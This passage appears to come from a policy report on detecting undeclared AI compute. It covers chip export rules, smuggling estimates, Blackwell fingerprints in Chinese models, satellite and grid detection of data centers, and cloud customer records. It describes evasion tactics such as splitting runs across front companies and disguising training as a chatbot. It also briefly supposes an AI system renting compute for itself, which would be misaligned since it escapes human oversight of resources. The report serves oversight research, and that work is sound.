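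The Chip Security Act would go further by legally requiring checks on exported chips. As of early December 2026, it was close to passing but was not yet law. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. In July, supporters moved to attach it and two other bills on exports to China to the annual defense bill, over Beijing's objections (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On December 3, Politico reported that Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had endorsed the measures (quoted in Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), his was the last approval they needed, and congressional leaders expected to release the defense bill within days. Congress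 has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

The committee's version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export or move between foreign owners. The department could choose timed replies, but it could also accept on-site audits or other methods. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the text calls for "periodic" audits when it should call for random ones, because an owner who knew the date could move the evidence beforehand. If officials accepted inventory records or a company's own assurances, the resulting records would come from methods that CSET considers insecure.

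Industry has disagreed about whether the stronger option is possible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026), citing an interview in MIT Technology Review, reports that Nvidia representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, that the company could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, but Foster's account is easier to believe because Nvidia decided to impose Fleet Intelligence on its customers.

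An earlier version of the bill also contained something close to a trigger. According to CSIS, it would have required exporters to tell the Commerce Department about credible evidence that somebody had diverted a chip, tampered with it or used it without authorization. The department would then have decided what to do.

These measures do not create a registry of the world's AI chips. The American rules concern exports, so they do not track chips that stay in the United States, and the bill would not cover old chips abroad that never change hands. A chip's location also does not identify its user. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might serve an American company's regional customers or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with Chinese ties. A location check would give the same result in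 both cases.

### How many chips go missing

Epoch AI estimated the scale of smuggling in two ways, one starting with chips that leave legitimate supply chains and the other with chips on sale in China. Both estimates should include every smuggled chip, so they should agree.

For the first method, the group compiled a database of allegations from indictments and news reports. The allegations cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Megaspeed and one other case account for almost 90% of the computing power. In the other case, the US Justice Department accuses several Supermicro employees of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. Prosecutors say that the front company had nowhere to store or use so many servers. A registry could have revealed this by comparing the buyer's orders with its floor space. Prosecutors state that $510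 million worth arrived in China, and imply that the true share was at least half.

Epoch AI reduced the total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never arrived, then increased it to allow for smuggling that nobody noticed. A rough version shows how the calculation works. Suppose that three quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of Megaspeed's missing chips and all the rest reached China. That gives about 190,000 H100-equivalents. If the reports are about 80% accurate, which is Epoch AI's middle assumption, about 150,000 remain. The answer then depends on how much of the smuggling investigators have detected:

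| Share detected | Implied total (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 80% | 190,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 10% | 1.5 million |

Epoch AI's full simulation for this method gives a median of 530,000 and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Varying only the detection rate, which nobody has measured, can produce nearly all of that range. Epoch's middle value for the rate, about 25%, draws on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, which investigators detect roughly a quarter and a third of the time, respectively. The comparison is reasonable because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier deals, but smugglers with a government's help might avoid detection more often than tax evaders do.

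The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters for the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024. The number of chips per seller is much less certain. Epoch AI mostly assumes between about 200 and 12,000 a year, following a study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. Epoch AI then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

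Averaging the two simulations gives the headline figure of 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The low end of this range is higher than the low end of either method, partly because averaging narrows a range when the errors in two estimates are independent. These errors may not be independent, since both estimates draw on some of the same cases and news reports, so the low end deserves less confidence than the published range suggests.

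Other estimates are of similar size, but they are not independent checks either. CNAS estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk used that study to estimate a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025. Tavenner cites an estimate of more than 450,000 chips for the same two years. This may be Epoch AI's estimate expressed in chips, since Epoch AI's 660,000 H100-equivalents correspond to 466,000 chips, many of them more powerful than an H100.

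Publicly available documents reveal far less. In *Covert Compute*, a report for the nonprofit research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) searched Chinese government records, trade data and company filings. Kondi found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, and that 50 shipments of restricted GPUs, worth about $13.4 million in total, had passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. At $35,000 per chip, the shipments would contain fewer than 400 chips. Together, the purchased and shipped chips are equal to about a thousandth of the number that Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved. Kondi says the findings almost certainly understate the problem. They do identify routes and buyers, which a statistical model can't.

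The documented cases are specific enough for an overseer to investigate, but they cover a small part of the likely total, and the estimate of that total doesn't show where the chips are. Even the low end of the estimate would be enough for almost three clusters like the one in the worked example, if somebody gathered the chips in one place. Some evidence suggests that many are scattered, since some sellers described orders of 200 or 300 chips and others sold only dozens a month.

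### Traces of restricted chips in published models

In November 2026, researchers found a way to look for the missing chips by examining the models that Chinese companies had trained. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, by Will DePue, concludes that six recent models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group carry traces of Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips after the H100's. Exporting Blackwell chips to China requires an American license, and nobody has reported one. Earlier models from the same four companies match Hopper, the H100's generation.

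The method relies on the random-looking numbers that a developer fills a model with before training. Software generates these numbers from a single starting value called a seed. A GPU divides this work among its processor cores, so the number of cores affects where each number ends up. Blackwell chips have 148 or 152 cores, depending on the version. Training then changes the numbers but leaves a faint trace of the originals. DePue recovered such traces from models that developers had published for download, and searched for the seed and type of chip that would reproduce them. For two of the models, DePue also confirmed the match on real Blackwell chips.

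Coincidence can't plausibly explain the matches. The search covered about 6 trillion combinations, so some were bound to look similar by luck, but the best lucky match should be only about 8 standard deviations above random variation. The strongest evidence for each of the six models is between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above it.

A mistake in the method is harder to rule out. DePue tested it on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it gave the right answer every time. With a sample that small, the true error rate could still be as high as about 12%. Another kind of chip might also leave the same trace. DePue found one candidate, specially configured AMD hardware, but ruled it out for one DeepSeek model and judged it very unlikely for the other five. The United States also restricts exports of that hardware to China, so its use would still be suspicious.

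The evidence that these companies had access to Blackwell chips is therefore strong, but it doesn't show that anyone smuggled them. The trace identifies the chip that generated the starting numbers, and a developer could in principle have done the training on other chips. The Blackwell chips could also have been outside China. DePue cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia were for use by ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Epoch AI's April 2026 smuggling estimate excludes such arrangements, which American rules generally allowed at the time.

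For a warning system, the size of the training runs may matter more than where the chips came from. DePue estimates that each run needed between 500 and 3,000 Blackwell chips for two or three months. By Epoch AI's figures, a Blackwell chip is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so the largest run would have used about 7,500 H100-equivalents. That is below the 10,000 at which Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find a data center. Together, the runs DePue sized would have needed only about 3% of the computing power that Epoch AI thinks smugglers have moved, so an overseer could account for nearly every smuggled chip and still miss enough to train models like these.

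Covert projects would be harder to catch this way, because the method needs a copy of the model, and a secret developer would not publish one. Now that the technique is public, a developer could also generate the starting numbers on a different chip. Some developers do not use Nvidia chips. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on other specialized AI chips, and DePue found no Nvidia trace in it. Nvidia's sales records and location checks would not have revealed that training run.

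## Can power use and satellite images reveal an undeclared AI data center?

Satellite images can reveal a large AI data center no matter who made its chips, and an overseer with access to electricity records can find much smaller ones. From this evidence, an observer can often tell that an undeclared site exists and roughly how big it is, but cannot yet reliably tell what its chips are computing, including whether they are training a model.

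### What a large site looks like from outside

Most of the equipment that brings power into a data center and carries heat out of it stands outdoors.

| Feature | What an observer can see | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | A gray yard with transformers, steel frames and power lines | It may serve a neighbor; in some countries it sits inside a building |
| On-site power plant | Rows of gas turbines with round exhaust stacks | Many data centers have none |
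| Backup generators | Rows of long, pale boxes beside the main hall | Their capacity may be far below the site's peak demand |
| Cooling | Boxes or towers with fans on top | Some designs have no obvious fans |
| Heat | Warm roofs, chillers and transformers in infrared images | Other industrial buildings are warm too |
| Construction | Cleared land, then foundations, steel and roofs | Warehouses go up in the same order |
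| Permits | The number of generators, building plans, the owner's name | Plans change, and many governments publish nothing |

Epoch AI, which maps AI data centers from public sources, looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation together, because that combination distinguishes a data center from a warehouse or factory. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends images at a resolution of at least 50 centimeters per pixel. Counting the small fans on a chiller requires about 30 centimeters per pixel. Commercial images cost between $15 and several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2, at ten meters per pixel, show cleared land and new buildings but not chiller fans.

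Overhead images have contradicted companies' accounts of their sites. In April 2025 Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures of its 100-megawatt site in Ajman were complete. But an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel seems not to have neared completion until August. xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus site in Memphis, but an aerial photograph showed 35. The company began removing the extra ones after public complaints.

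The locations of both sites were already public, though. The Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite images good for following construction but poorly suited to finding data centers whose locations are unknown. The images also reveal little about a finished site. Cars in the parking lot show that staff are there, but not that the chips are running.

Infrared images might fill that gap, because a working data center gives off much more heat than an idle one. On March 30, 2026, SatVu launched HotSat-2, a thermal satellite with a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. The Federation of American Scientists expects that to be sharp enough to show useful detail on buildings, but leaves the testing to future research. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to judge when a site has started operating. A foreign government could rarely do the same, because a drone has to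 fly close to the building.

### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI starts with company announcements, news reports, social media posts and commercial databases. If a report names only a county, the researchers search free satellite images for large patches of cleared land and compare any new buildings with the company's known designs. They found an Amazon site in Madison County, Mississippi, this way. They also found Amazon and Microsoft sites by accident while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio.

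Once the researchers know the location, they obtain sharper images and look for documents. In the United States, a data center normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators, and the permit shows at least how many there are and how much power they can supply. The application may also include blueprints and the owner's name.

The researchers can then estimate the site's computing power from its cooling equipment. Suppose that an image shows enough chillers to remove about 160 megawatts of heat from an unknown site:

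1. The researchers identify the type of cooling, count the units and count or measure their fans. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts these figures into a cooling capacity of 160 megawatts.
2. They divide by an overhead, because some of the heat comes from lighting and power supplies. An overhead of 1.1, assumed here for illustration, leaves 145 megawatts of IT power, which is the power available to the computers.
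3. They multiply the IT power by 1.4, or by 1.2 if the owner is a giant such as Google or Amazon, to include cooling and other losses. The whole site could then draw about 200 megawatts.
4. They infer the type of chip from the owner's recent purchases and divide the IT power by what each chip needs, including its share of the servers and network. An H100 needs about 1.45 kilowatts, so the site could hold 100,000 of them.

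This is the cluster from the earlier worked example, which drew 130 megawatts. The estimate of 200 megawatts is higher because it is for the most the site could draw. Epoch AI finds that data centers' average power use is typically 60–80% of their capacity.

The true cooling capacity can be between half and twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment, so the chillers in the example could serve between 50,000 and 200,000 H100s. In practice the errors have been smaller. At a Google site in Omaha, the model estimated 210.5 megawatts from seven cooling towers with two fans each, almost exactly the capacity in a permit. Where Epoch AI had only another estimate for comparison, the model's result was between 77% and 118% of it. Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same data, however, which makes the agreement weaker evidence of accuracy. It expects its estimates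 of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, which would mean 71,000 to 140,000 H100s in the example.

A wrong guess about the chips can matter just as much. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the most IT power of any known AI data center, at 1,037 megawatts, and computing power equal to 818,000 H100s. Colossus 2 in Memphis has less power, 946 megawatts, but computing power equal to 1.1 million H100s, because it uses different chips. If the unknown site had chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, its 145 megawatts would support about 170,000 H100-equivalents instead of 100,000. The chips are hardest to identify at an undeclared site, because an observer who does not know the owner cannot check which chips the owner bought.

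Misidentifying the type of cooling can produce a much larger error. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size. The group therefore checks its results against other evidence where it can. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, estimates from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and the group settled on 147.

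### How much the maps miss

Epoch AI's map now covers 96 sites, which can draw a combined 19.6 gigawatts, including cooling, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. On December 3, 2026, the group estimated that the map covered 46% of the world's working AI compute, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. That is roughly triple the 15% reported for November 2025 in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

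If the unmapped sites use power about as efficiently as the mapped ones, they can still draw around 23 gigawatts, enough for more than a hundred clusters like the one in the example. Even if the true coverage were 79%, the unmapped sites would have room for about 25 such clusters. A site's absence from the map is therefore no reason for suspicion.

Most of these sites are probably missing because nobody has looked hard enough for them, although some companies keep sites secret for commercial reasons. Epoch AI prioritizes the largest data centers, mostly those that opened in 2024 or later. It warns that the many sites below 100 megawatts are less likely to attract attention and "could add up to significant levels of AI compute". By the ratios above, a 100-megawatt site could hold about 50,000 H100s, half as many as the example cluster.

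Governments may be able to find smaller sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit for reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty on superintelligence, gave a similar figure for intelligence agencies. An agency can buy more images than a nonprofit and combine them with intercepted messages and informants' reports. Still, 10 megawatts seems optimistic for a search with no other leads. The Federation of American Scientists warns that even data centers of 50 to 100 megawatts or more may be too generic to recognize without already knowing where they are.

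Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites is the first part of an agreement to become impractical as dangerous training takes less compute. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, so there are far more buildings to check. Data centers on the seabed are a lesser concern. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (September 2026), Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser concluded that evaders are comparatively unlikely to use them, and that satellites and ship tracking would detect them best during construction and maintenance.

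### Finding small sites on the electricity grid

Electricity meters can detect sites far too small for a satellite to spot. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) considers a cluster of 16 H100s, the largest the draft treaty would leave unregistered. With cooling, it would draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households. That would stand out on a home's meter but not on a business's, since about 943,000 American commercial buildings draw more than 25 kilowatts on average.

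The cluster's steadiness is more unusual than its size. Engineers measure steadiness by the load factor:

load factor = average power ÷ peak power.

A typical business uses much less electricity at night and has a load factor of about 0.5, compared with nearly 1 for a cluster that runs around the clock. Parshall looked for buildings that average more than 50 kilowatts, about the load of 30 H100s, and usually have a monthly load factor above 0.9. Only 6 of 796 buildings in a collection of real meter readings qualified. In a government model of the national building stock, about 8 of 492,000 did.

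If the rate in the real readings held nationally, about 3,700 innocent buildings would match the description, compared with 8 in the model. The readings do not come from a representative sample, and a model built around typical buildings may leave out unusual ones, so the true number could be anywhere between the two. A national inspectorate could manage even 3,700 visits, since the American workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

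Utilities already find loads of this size. In 2018 a utility in Washington State found cryptocurrency mines in homes by watching for sustained jumps in electricity use. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, because some of them might be growing cannabis. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued over the practice, so similar searches for AI chips might end up in court.

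Cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing electricity at up to 4,000 sites, and Parshall estimates that each site used 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility BC Hydro compared the power entering local lines with the total on its customers' meters, located the differences and reduced the theft by more than 80%. This is good evidence that a utility can track down thousands of small loads, but the method only detects stolen electricity, so it would miss an undeclared data center that pays its bills.

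Access to the data limits all of these methods. Parshall assumes that the overseer can trust the grid's measurements, which is reasonable for a regulator in its own country. A foreign government would need the other country's permission to see those measurements, but it can photograph a data center from orbit without permission.

### How training differs from other uses of power

Cryptocurrency mines and smelters run day and night, as AI data centers do, so a high load factor does not identify AI. To tell them apart, an observer has to look at how the power draw changes from second to second.

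| Load | Over a day | From second to second |
|---|---|---|
| AI training | High around the clock, with drops when a run stops | Large, regular swings |
| AI inference | Follows demand from users | Smaller, irregular changes |
| Cryptocurrency mining | High around the clock | Fairly steady, because the machines work independently |
| Electric arc furnace | High during each melt | Large, irregular swings |
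| Ordinary business | High in working hours | Many small, unrelated changes |

During training, thousands of chips calculate together, pause to exchange results, and then start calculating again. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that an H100's power falls by 80% within milliseconds when the exchange begins, and that the power of a 50,000-chip job might swing between 35 and 7 megawatts. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) calculates a swing of 66.7 megawatts for an example cluster of 100,000 chips, about half the cluster's average power. The same paper reports that measured swings repeat at intervals ranging from one second to a few tens of seconds.

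Inference uses the same chips as training, but they don't draw power in a shared rhythm. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) explains that fewer servers may need to work in step, so the fluctuations are smaller. Requests also arrive at different times and take different amounts of work, which blurs any regular pattern.

The best public measurements of training come from Dominion Energy, a utility in Virginia. *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift* (Mishra, Delaree and colleagues, 2026) describes a 100-megawatt AI training load that the company recorded for more than a year with instruments on the grid. The main cycle in the load's power use took more than a second. The pattern would last for days or weeks and then change abruptly, which Mishra and colleagues attribute to changes in how the operator set up the work. In a three-hour recording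 from July 2025, their software found all five bursts of additional, faster activity and raised no false alarms in the quiet periods.

Cheerla and Yogarathnam (2026) recount in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* that a cycle of about 2.5 seconds in Dominion's records at first looked like a grid stability problem. Long-term measurements showed that it came from computing.

Electric arc furnaces, which melt scrap steel, are the industrial loads most likely to cause similar disturbances. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) reports that in May 2026 NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, named AI training and arc furnaces as the loads most likely to introduce oscillations. The disturbances from the two can look quite different. Mishra and colleagues attribute one disturbance near another data center to a furnace, and the energy of that disturbance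 was spread over many frequencies instead of concentrated in a steady oscillation.

For the largest loads, an investigator could also check each possible industrial explanation. Parshall estimates that only about fifty industrial sites in the United States draw an average of 150 megawatts or more. All are in well-documented industries, such as oil refining, steel and chemicals.

### Has anyone told these loads apart from outside?

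Dominion's measurements show that a training run can be visible from the grid, but the company knew which customer it was recording. Nobody appears to have published a test in which an observer used real measurements taken from outside a training site to distinguish it, without knowing its identity, from mines, factories and other data centers.

Researchers have had more success with measurements taken inside the building, though an inspector would need access to take them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, separated training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy, using 930 five-second recordings from a probe that took ten million readings a second on a single H200 chip.

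A meter on the site's main power supply would be far less intrusive. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a detector that follows the rhythm of training even when it speeds up or slows down. On five-minute stretches of simulated data, it recognized at least 96% of training runs by operators who were not trying to hide them. It raised a false alarm on 1% of the stretches in which the main job was inference. A day contains 288 such stretches, so a site running mainly inference would set off about three false alarms daily. Combining the evidence over a day reduced this to three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days.

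The detector needs at least two readings a second. American smart meters usually record consumption every 15 minutes or every hour, which is enough to calculate a load factor but far too infrequent to show the rhythm. Suitable equipment does exist, since the instruments used for Dominion's measurements take 30 readings a second.

A bigger problem is that the detector recognizes a repeating pattern that training is not alone in producing. Kimpson and colleagues found that other computing jobs with a similar cycle also set it off, as could a badly adjusted control system. They have not tried it on a real data center with many chips. Real data is lacking across the field. Cheerla and Yogarathnam found that almost all simulation studies of these power swings use artificial power profiles or ones inferred from computer activity logs.

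When a load suddenly disappears at the grid connection, a training run may have ended, or the site may have switched to its backup supply. *Data Center Load Reductions* (Alalem Albustami, Taha and colleagues, 2026) shows that electrical readings there cannot always distinguish between the two. In July 2026, data centers using about 3,800 megawatts switched to backup power after a single fault on the grid that serves Virginia and neighboring states.

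Grid operators may be able to compare patterns of power use across several sites with the readings their control rooms already receive, as *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) proposes. If several campuses are working on one training job, their power use rises and falls together, so matching patterns could show that apparently separate sites belong to one project.

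The rhythm may become fainter even at sites that are not trying to hide it, because large swings can damage the grid and utilities have begun to restrict them. Southern Company, an American utility, limits slow, regular swings to 10 megawatts at the point where a large site connects. The example cluster would have to smooth its power use considerably to comply. The absence of a rhythm would therefore not be evidence that nobody was training a model.

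### Should an overseer track chips or data centers?

Small sites are hard to find from outside, which is the main argument for tracking chips instead. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, roughly what 5,500 American homes use, and concludes that this is too little to reveal a secret data center. Data centers of 10 megawatts are also fairly common, so an unexplained one would not stand out by its size. The paper cites a 2023 estimate that about 500 data centers worldwide have more than 10 megawatts of capacity, and the construction boom since then has almost certainly raised the number.

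The search gets harder each year as chips become more efficient. According to the same paper, the amount of computing chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, computing power that takes 130 megawatts on H100s would take 32 megawatts on chips three years newer. Splitting a training run across many smaller sites weakens the evidence further.

Looking for data centers would also involve inspecting many that have no AI chips. When the paper appeared in November 2024, more than 80% of data center power went to non-AI computing. Some of those data centers run classified government networks, and their owners would resist inspection. To track new AI chips from production onward instead, auditors would need to watch fewer than 20 factories.

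The paper accepts the common argument that the largest sites will remain conspicuous. Even a slow project would need a large building. Parshall estimates that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP spread over two years would need about 20,000 H100s drawing 32 megawatts, with at least 4,000 square meters of floor space for the chips and another 1,000 for cooling.

Which side is right depends on whether the overseer is worried about the largest training runs or about any model that reaches a fixed level of ability. If frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year while chips become 1.6 times as efficient, the power behind the largest runs will roughly triple each year if the runs don't get longer, making them easier to see. But the power needed to reach a fixed level of ability will fall. At the threefold yearly improvement in training methods mentioned earlier, the power needed to match the example's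 model would drop from 130 to 5 megawatts in three years, and more efficient chips would cut it to little more than 1. Even a much slower rate of improvement would soon bring it below the 10 megawatts at which satellites are supposed to be reliable.

Satellite images can help an overseer a lot if the goal is to stop anyone from overtaking the leading developers, especially in a country that makes its own chips and doesn't let foreign auditors count them. But if the goal is to keep today's most dangerous AI abilities from spreading, the overseer needs to know where the chips are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends monitoring both data centers and chips, but says that monitoring data centers alone may be enough for a government regulating companies within its own borders.

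## Can cloud customer records and company logs show compute that does not add up?

A cloud provider's records can show how much compute a customer has rented and, with some risk of error, whether the customer is training a large model. They are less useful when the customer splits the work among several accounts under different names. A company that runs its own chips has fuller records than any cloud provider, but outsiders must trust those records or audit them. Even a robust audit might leave about 6% of a company's compute in doubt, and at the largest AI companies that is enough to train a frontier model.

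### What a cloud provider knows

Building a data center costs so much that many developers rent chips instead. The provider does not normally look at a customer's code or data, but it learns a lot from reserving the machines, billing the customer and keeping the equipment running. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) argues that this makes providers useful intermediaries between developers and regulators, much as banks help governments detect money laundering. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) summarizes which records exist.

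| Record | Does the provider have it? | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, payment card, IP addresses | Yes | Who the customer claims to be |
| Number and type of machines, length of rental | Yes | The most computing the customer could have done |
| Traffic between machines and in and out of the cluster; energy use | Yes, for monitoring the equipment | Whether the chips work together, and whether they serve outside users |
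| How busy each chip's processor and memory are | At some providers | How much computing the customer really did |
| Code, training data, settings | No | What the customer is training |

The size of a job follows from the bill:

compute = chips × hours × 3,600 × FLOP per second per chip × utilization.

A customer who rents 4,000 H100s for 30 days is billed for 2.88 million chip-hours. At full speed, the chips could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, the level at which the EU's extra duties begin. At 40% utilization, they would perform about 4 × 10²⁴. Billing records therefore show only the most compute the customer could have used, and the provider needs utilization data to estimate the actual amount.

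To infer the type of job, the provider would combine several records. Training produces constant traffic among the chips but little with the outside world, whereas a chatbot receives requests and sends replies all day. A weather simulation may also use many connected machines, so to distinguish it from training, a provider might need to look at how the job uses the chips' processors and memory. Heim and colleagues conclude that providers can probably develop such tests with data they largely already have, but they list making the tests robust against deliberate deception by customers as an unsolved problem.

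Answering some questions, such as what data a model learned from or whether its developer ran a particular safety test, requires access to the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will eventually let a customer prove such facts without revealing anything else. According to Seferis and Fist, the necessary technology exists but would take two to four years to build into AI chips.

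An advantage of cloud records over satellite images and chip counts is that the provider holding them can also act on them, by suspending an account within minutes. A government that finds a suspicious building has to get inside before it can act.

### Dividing a run among several accounts

Seferis and Fist examine what they call compute structuring, the AI equivalent of money launderers splitting a large payment so that no part is big enough for the bank to report. A developer could train a model in stages, saving the partly trained model and continuing under another account each time. It could also train on several accounts at once and share updates between them. Or it could disguise the job, for example by generating fake internet traffic so that training resembles a chatbot service.

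Their method for catching these tricks rests on five assumptions:

1. Fewer than ten cloud providers are able to support a frontier training run.
2. Those providers can record the measurements in the table, apart from code and data.
3. They can verify who their customers are.
4. They report large jobs to one another or to a central body.
5. A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months.

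The fourth is only partly true today. The first has probably become weaker, because a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs 29,000 H100s for a hundred days, and the world had the equivalent of about 22 million H100s at the end of 2025. Seferis and Fist do not think the exact number of providers matters, but every additional provider has to join the reporting system.

Under this method, the provider first records a job as training if the customer declares it to be. Otherwise, the provider checks whether the job exceeds thresholds for total compute, compute per second, and the speed of the connections between its machines. A job that exceeds all three counts as training, and one that exceeds only one or two counts as potentially training. The provider then adds together the suspect jobs that a customer ran one after another, and those that ran at the same time while exchanging a lot of data. If the combined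 total or rate is too high, the customer goes on a list for inspection.

Staged training is the easiest trick to catch. Suppose that the developer in the worked example divides its run into 40 jobs of two and a half days each. Each job uses less than 10²⁵ FLOP but still exceeds the threshold of 10²⁴ that Seferis and Fist suggest for single jobs, so every job would attract attention. They also suggest limiting compute per second so that a frontier run would take at least three years. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, that limit is about 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, the top speed of roughly 1,000 H100s. The developer would exceed it even with staged training, because it still uses 100,000 H100s at a time.

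A disguised training job would still exceed the thresholds in this test, because a developer can add fake activity but cannot remove the computation that training requires. However, a real chatbot service of the same size would exceed them too.

Seferis and Fist accept a high rate of false alarms because they expect few inspections, since few companies can afford frontier training. But their own rate limit undermines this argument. A thousand H100s cost about $35 million, which many companies can afford even if they could never pay for a frontier run. The world's stock at the end of 2025 could in principle have supplied 22,000 customers of that size, so an inspectorate would need some other way to choose which to inspect.

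The hardest case is a run split among many accounts at the same time. A hundred front companies could each rent just under 1,000 H100s. The method starts from the customer's identity, so it would add their jobs together only if somebody had discovered that the companies had one owner. Otherwise, the provider would have to notice the data passing between them.

In ordinary training, the traffic between accounts would be easy to spot, because the machines exchange roughly the whole model after every step. But researchers have trained small models with about 500 times less communication. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters of two bytes each, training takes 100,000 steps, and the accounts exchange updates every 500 steps. Each account would send 2 terabytes 200 times, or 4 terabytes a day over a hundred days. That averages less than 400 megabits per second, and many ordinary businesses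 use more. Seferis and Fist argue that a frontier run's traffic would be easy to detect even if it were 1,000 times lower than usual. They also mention the regular timing of the exchanges, which seems a better clue than the volume.

They acknowledge that their method would fail if developers learned to train the parts of a frontier model almost independently. The experiments they cite, from 2023 and 2024, involved models of at most a billion parameters and four servers with eight H100s each, so they are weak evidence about what is possible with a hundred thousand chips. There is even less evidence for the detection method. Seferis and Fist argue for it step by step but do not test it on real or simulated jobs, and they note that public datasets of cloud workloads do not represent frontier training.

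### From customer checks to the remote access rule

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require a business to identify its customers, come from banking. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government apply them to cloud providers. At the time, American providers did not have to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips, and a Chinese company that could not legally import a chip could use the same chip over the internet.

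Egan and Heim wanted the duties to begin at a threshold of total compute. Providers could calculate the total from the chip-hours they billed, and the government would revise the threshold as training became more efficient. Above it, a provider would keep records, look for fraud and report customers who matched a high-risk profile. The Commerce Department would run the scheme, and the United States would press other countries to adopt it. Egan and Heim preferred this to a ban on Chinese customers, because a provider can watch how much compute a customer uses and withdraw access at any time, whereas nobody can recall an exported chip. They also wanted providers to check that each customer was a real legal entity, partly in case an AI system tried to rent compute for itself.

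The US government soon adopted part of the idea. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required the Commerce Department to make cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report any who trained a highly capable model. The department proposed a rule in January 2024. The order also required companies to report any cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, the top speed of the 100,000 H100s in the worked example. These reports would have created an official list of the largest American clusters, which would have made an undeclared one easier to spot. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed the basis for both reporting duties.

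KYC requirements returned through export controls. A rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 allows certain chip exports to China if, among other conditions, the recipient uses "rigorous" KYC procedures to stop unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a much broader measure, took effect on November 19, 2026. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the aim as stopping companies from using data centers in third countries to get around restrictions on physical shipments.

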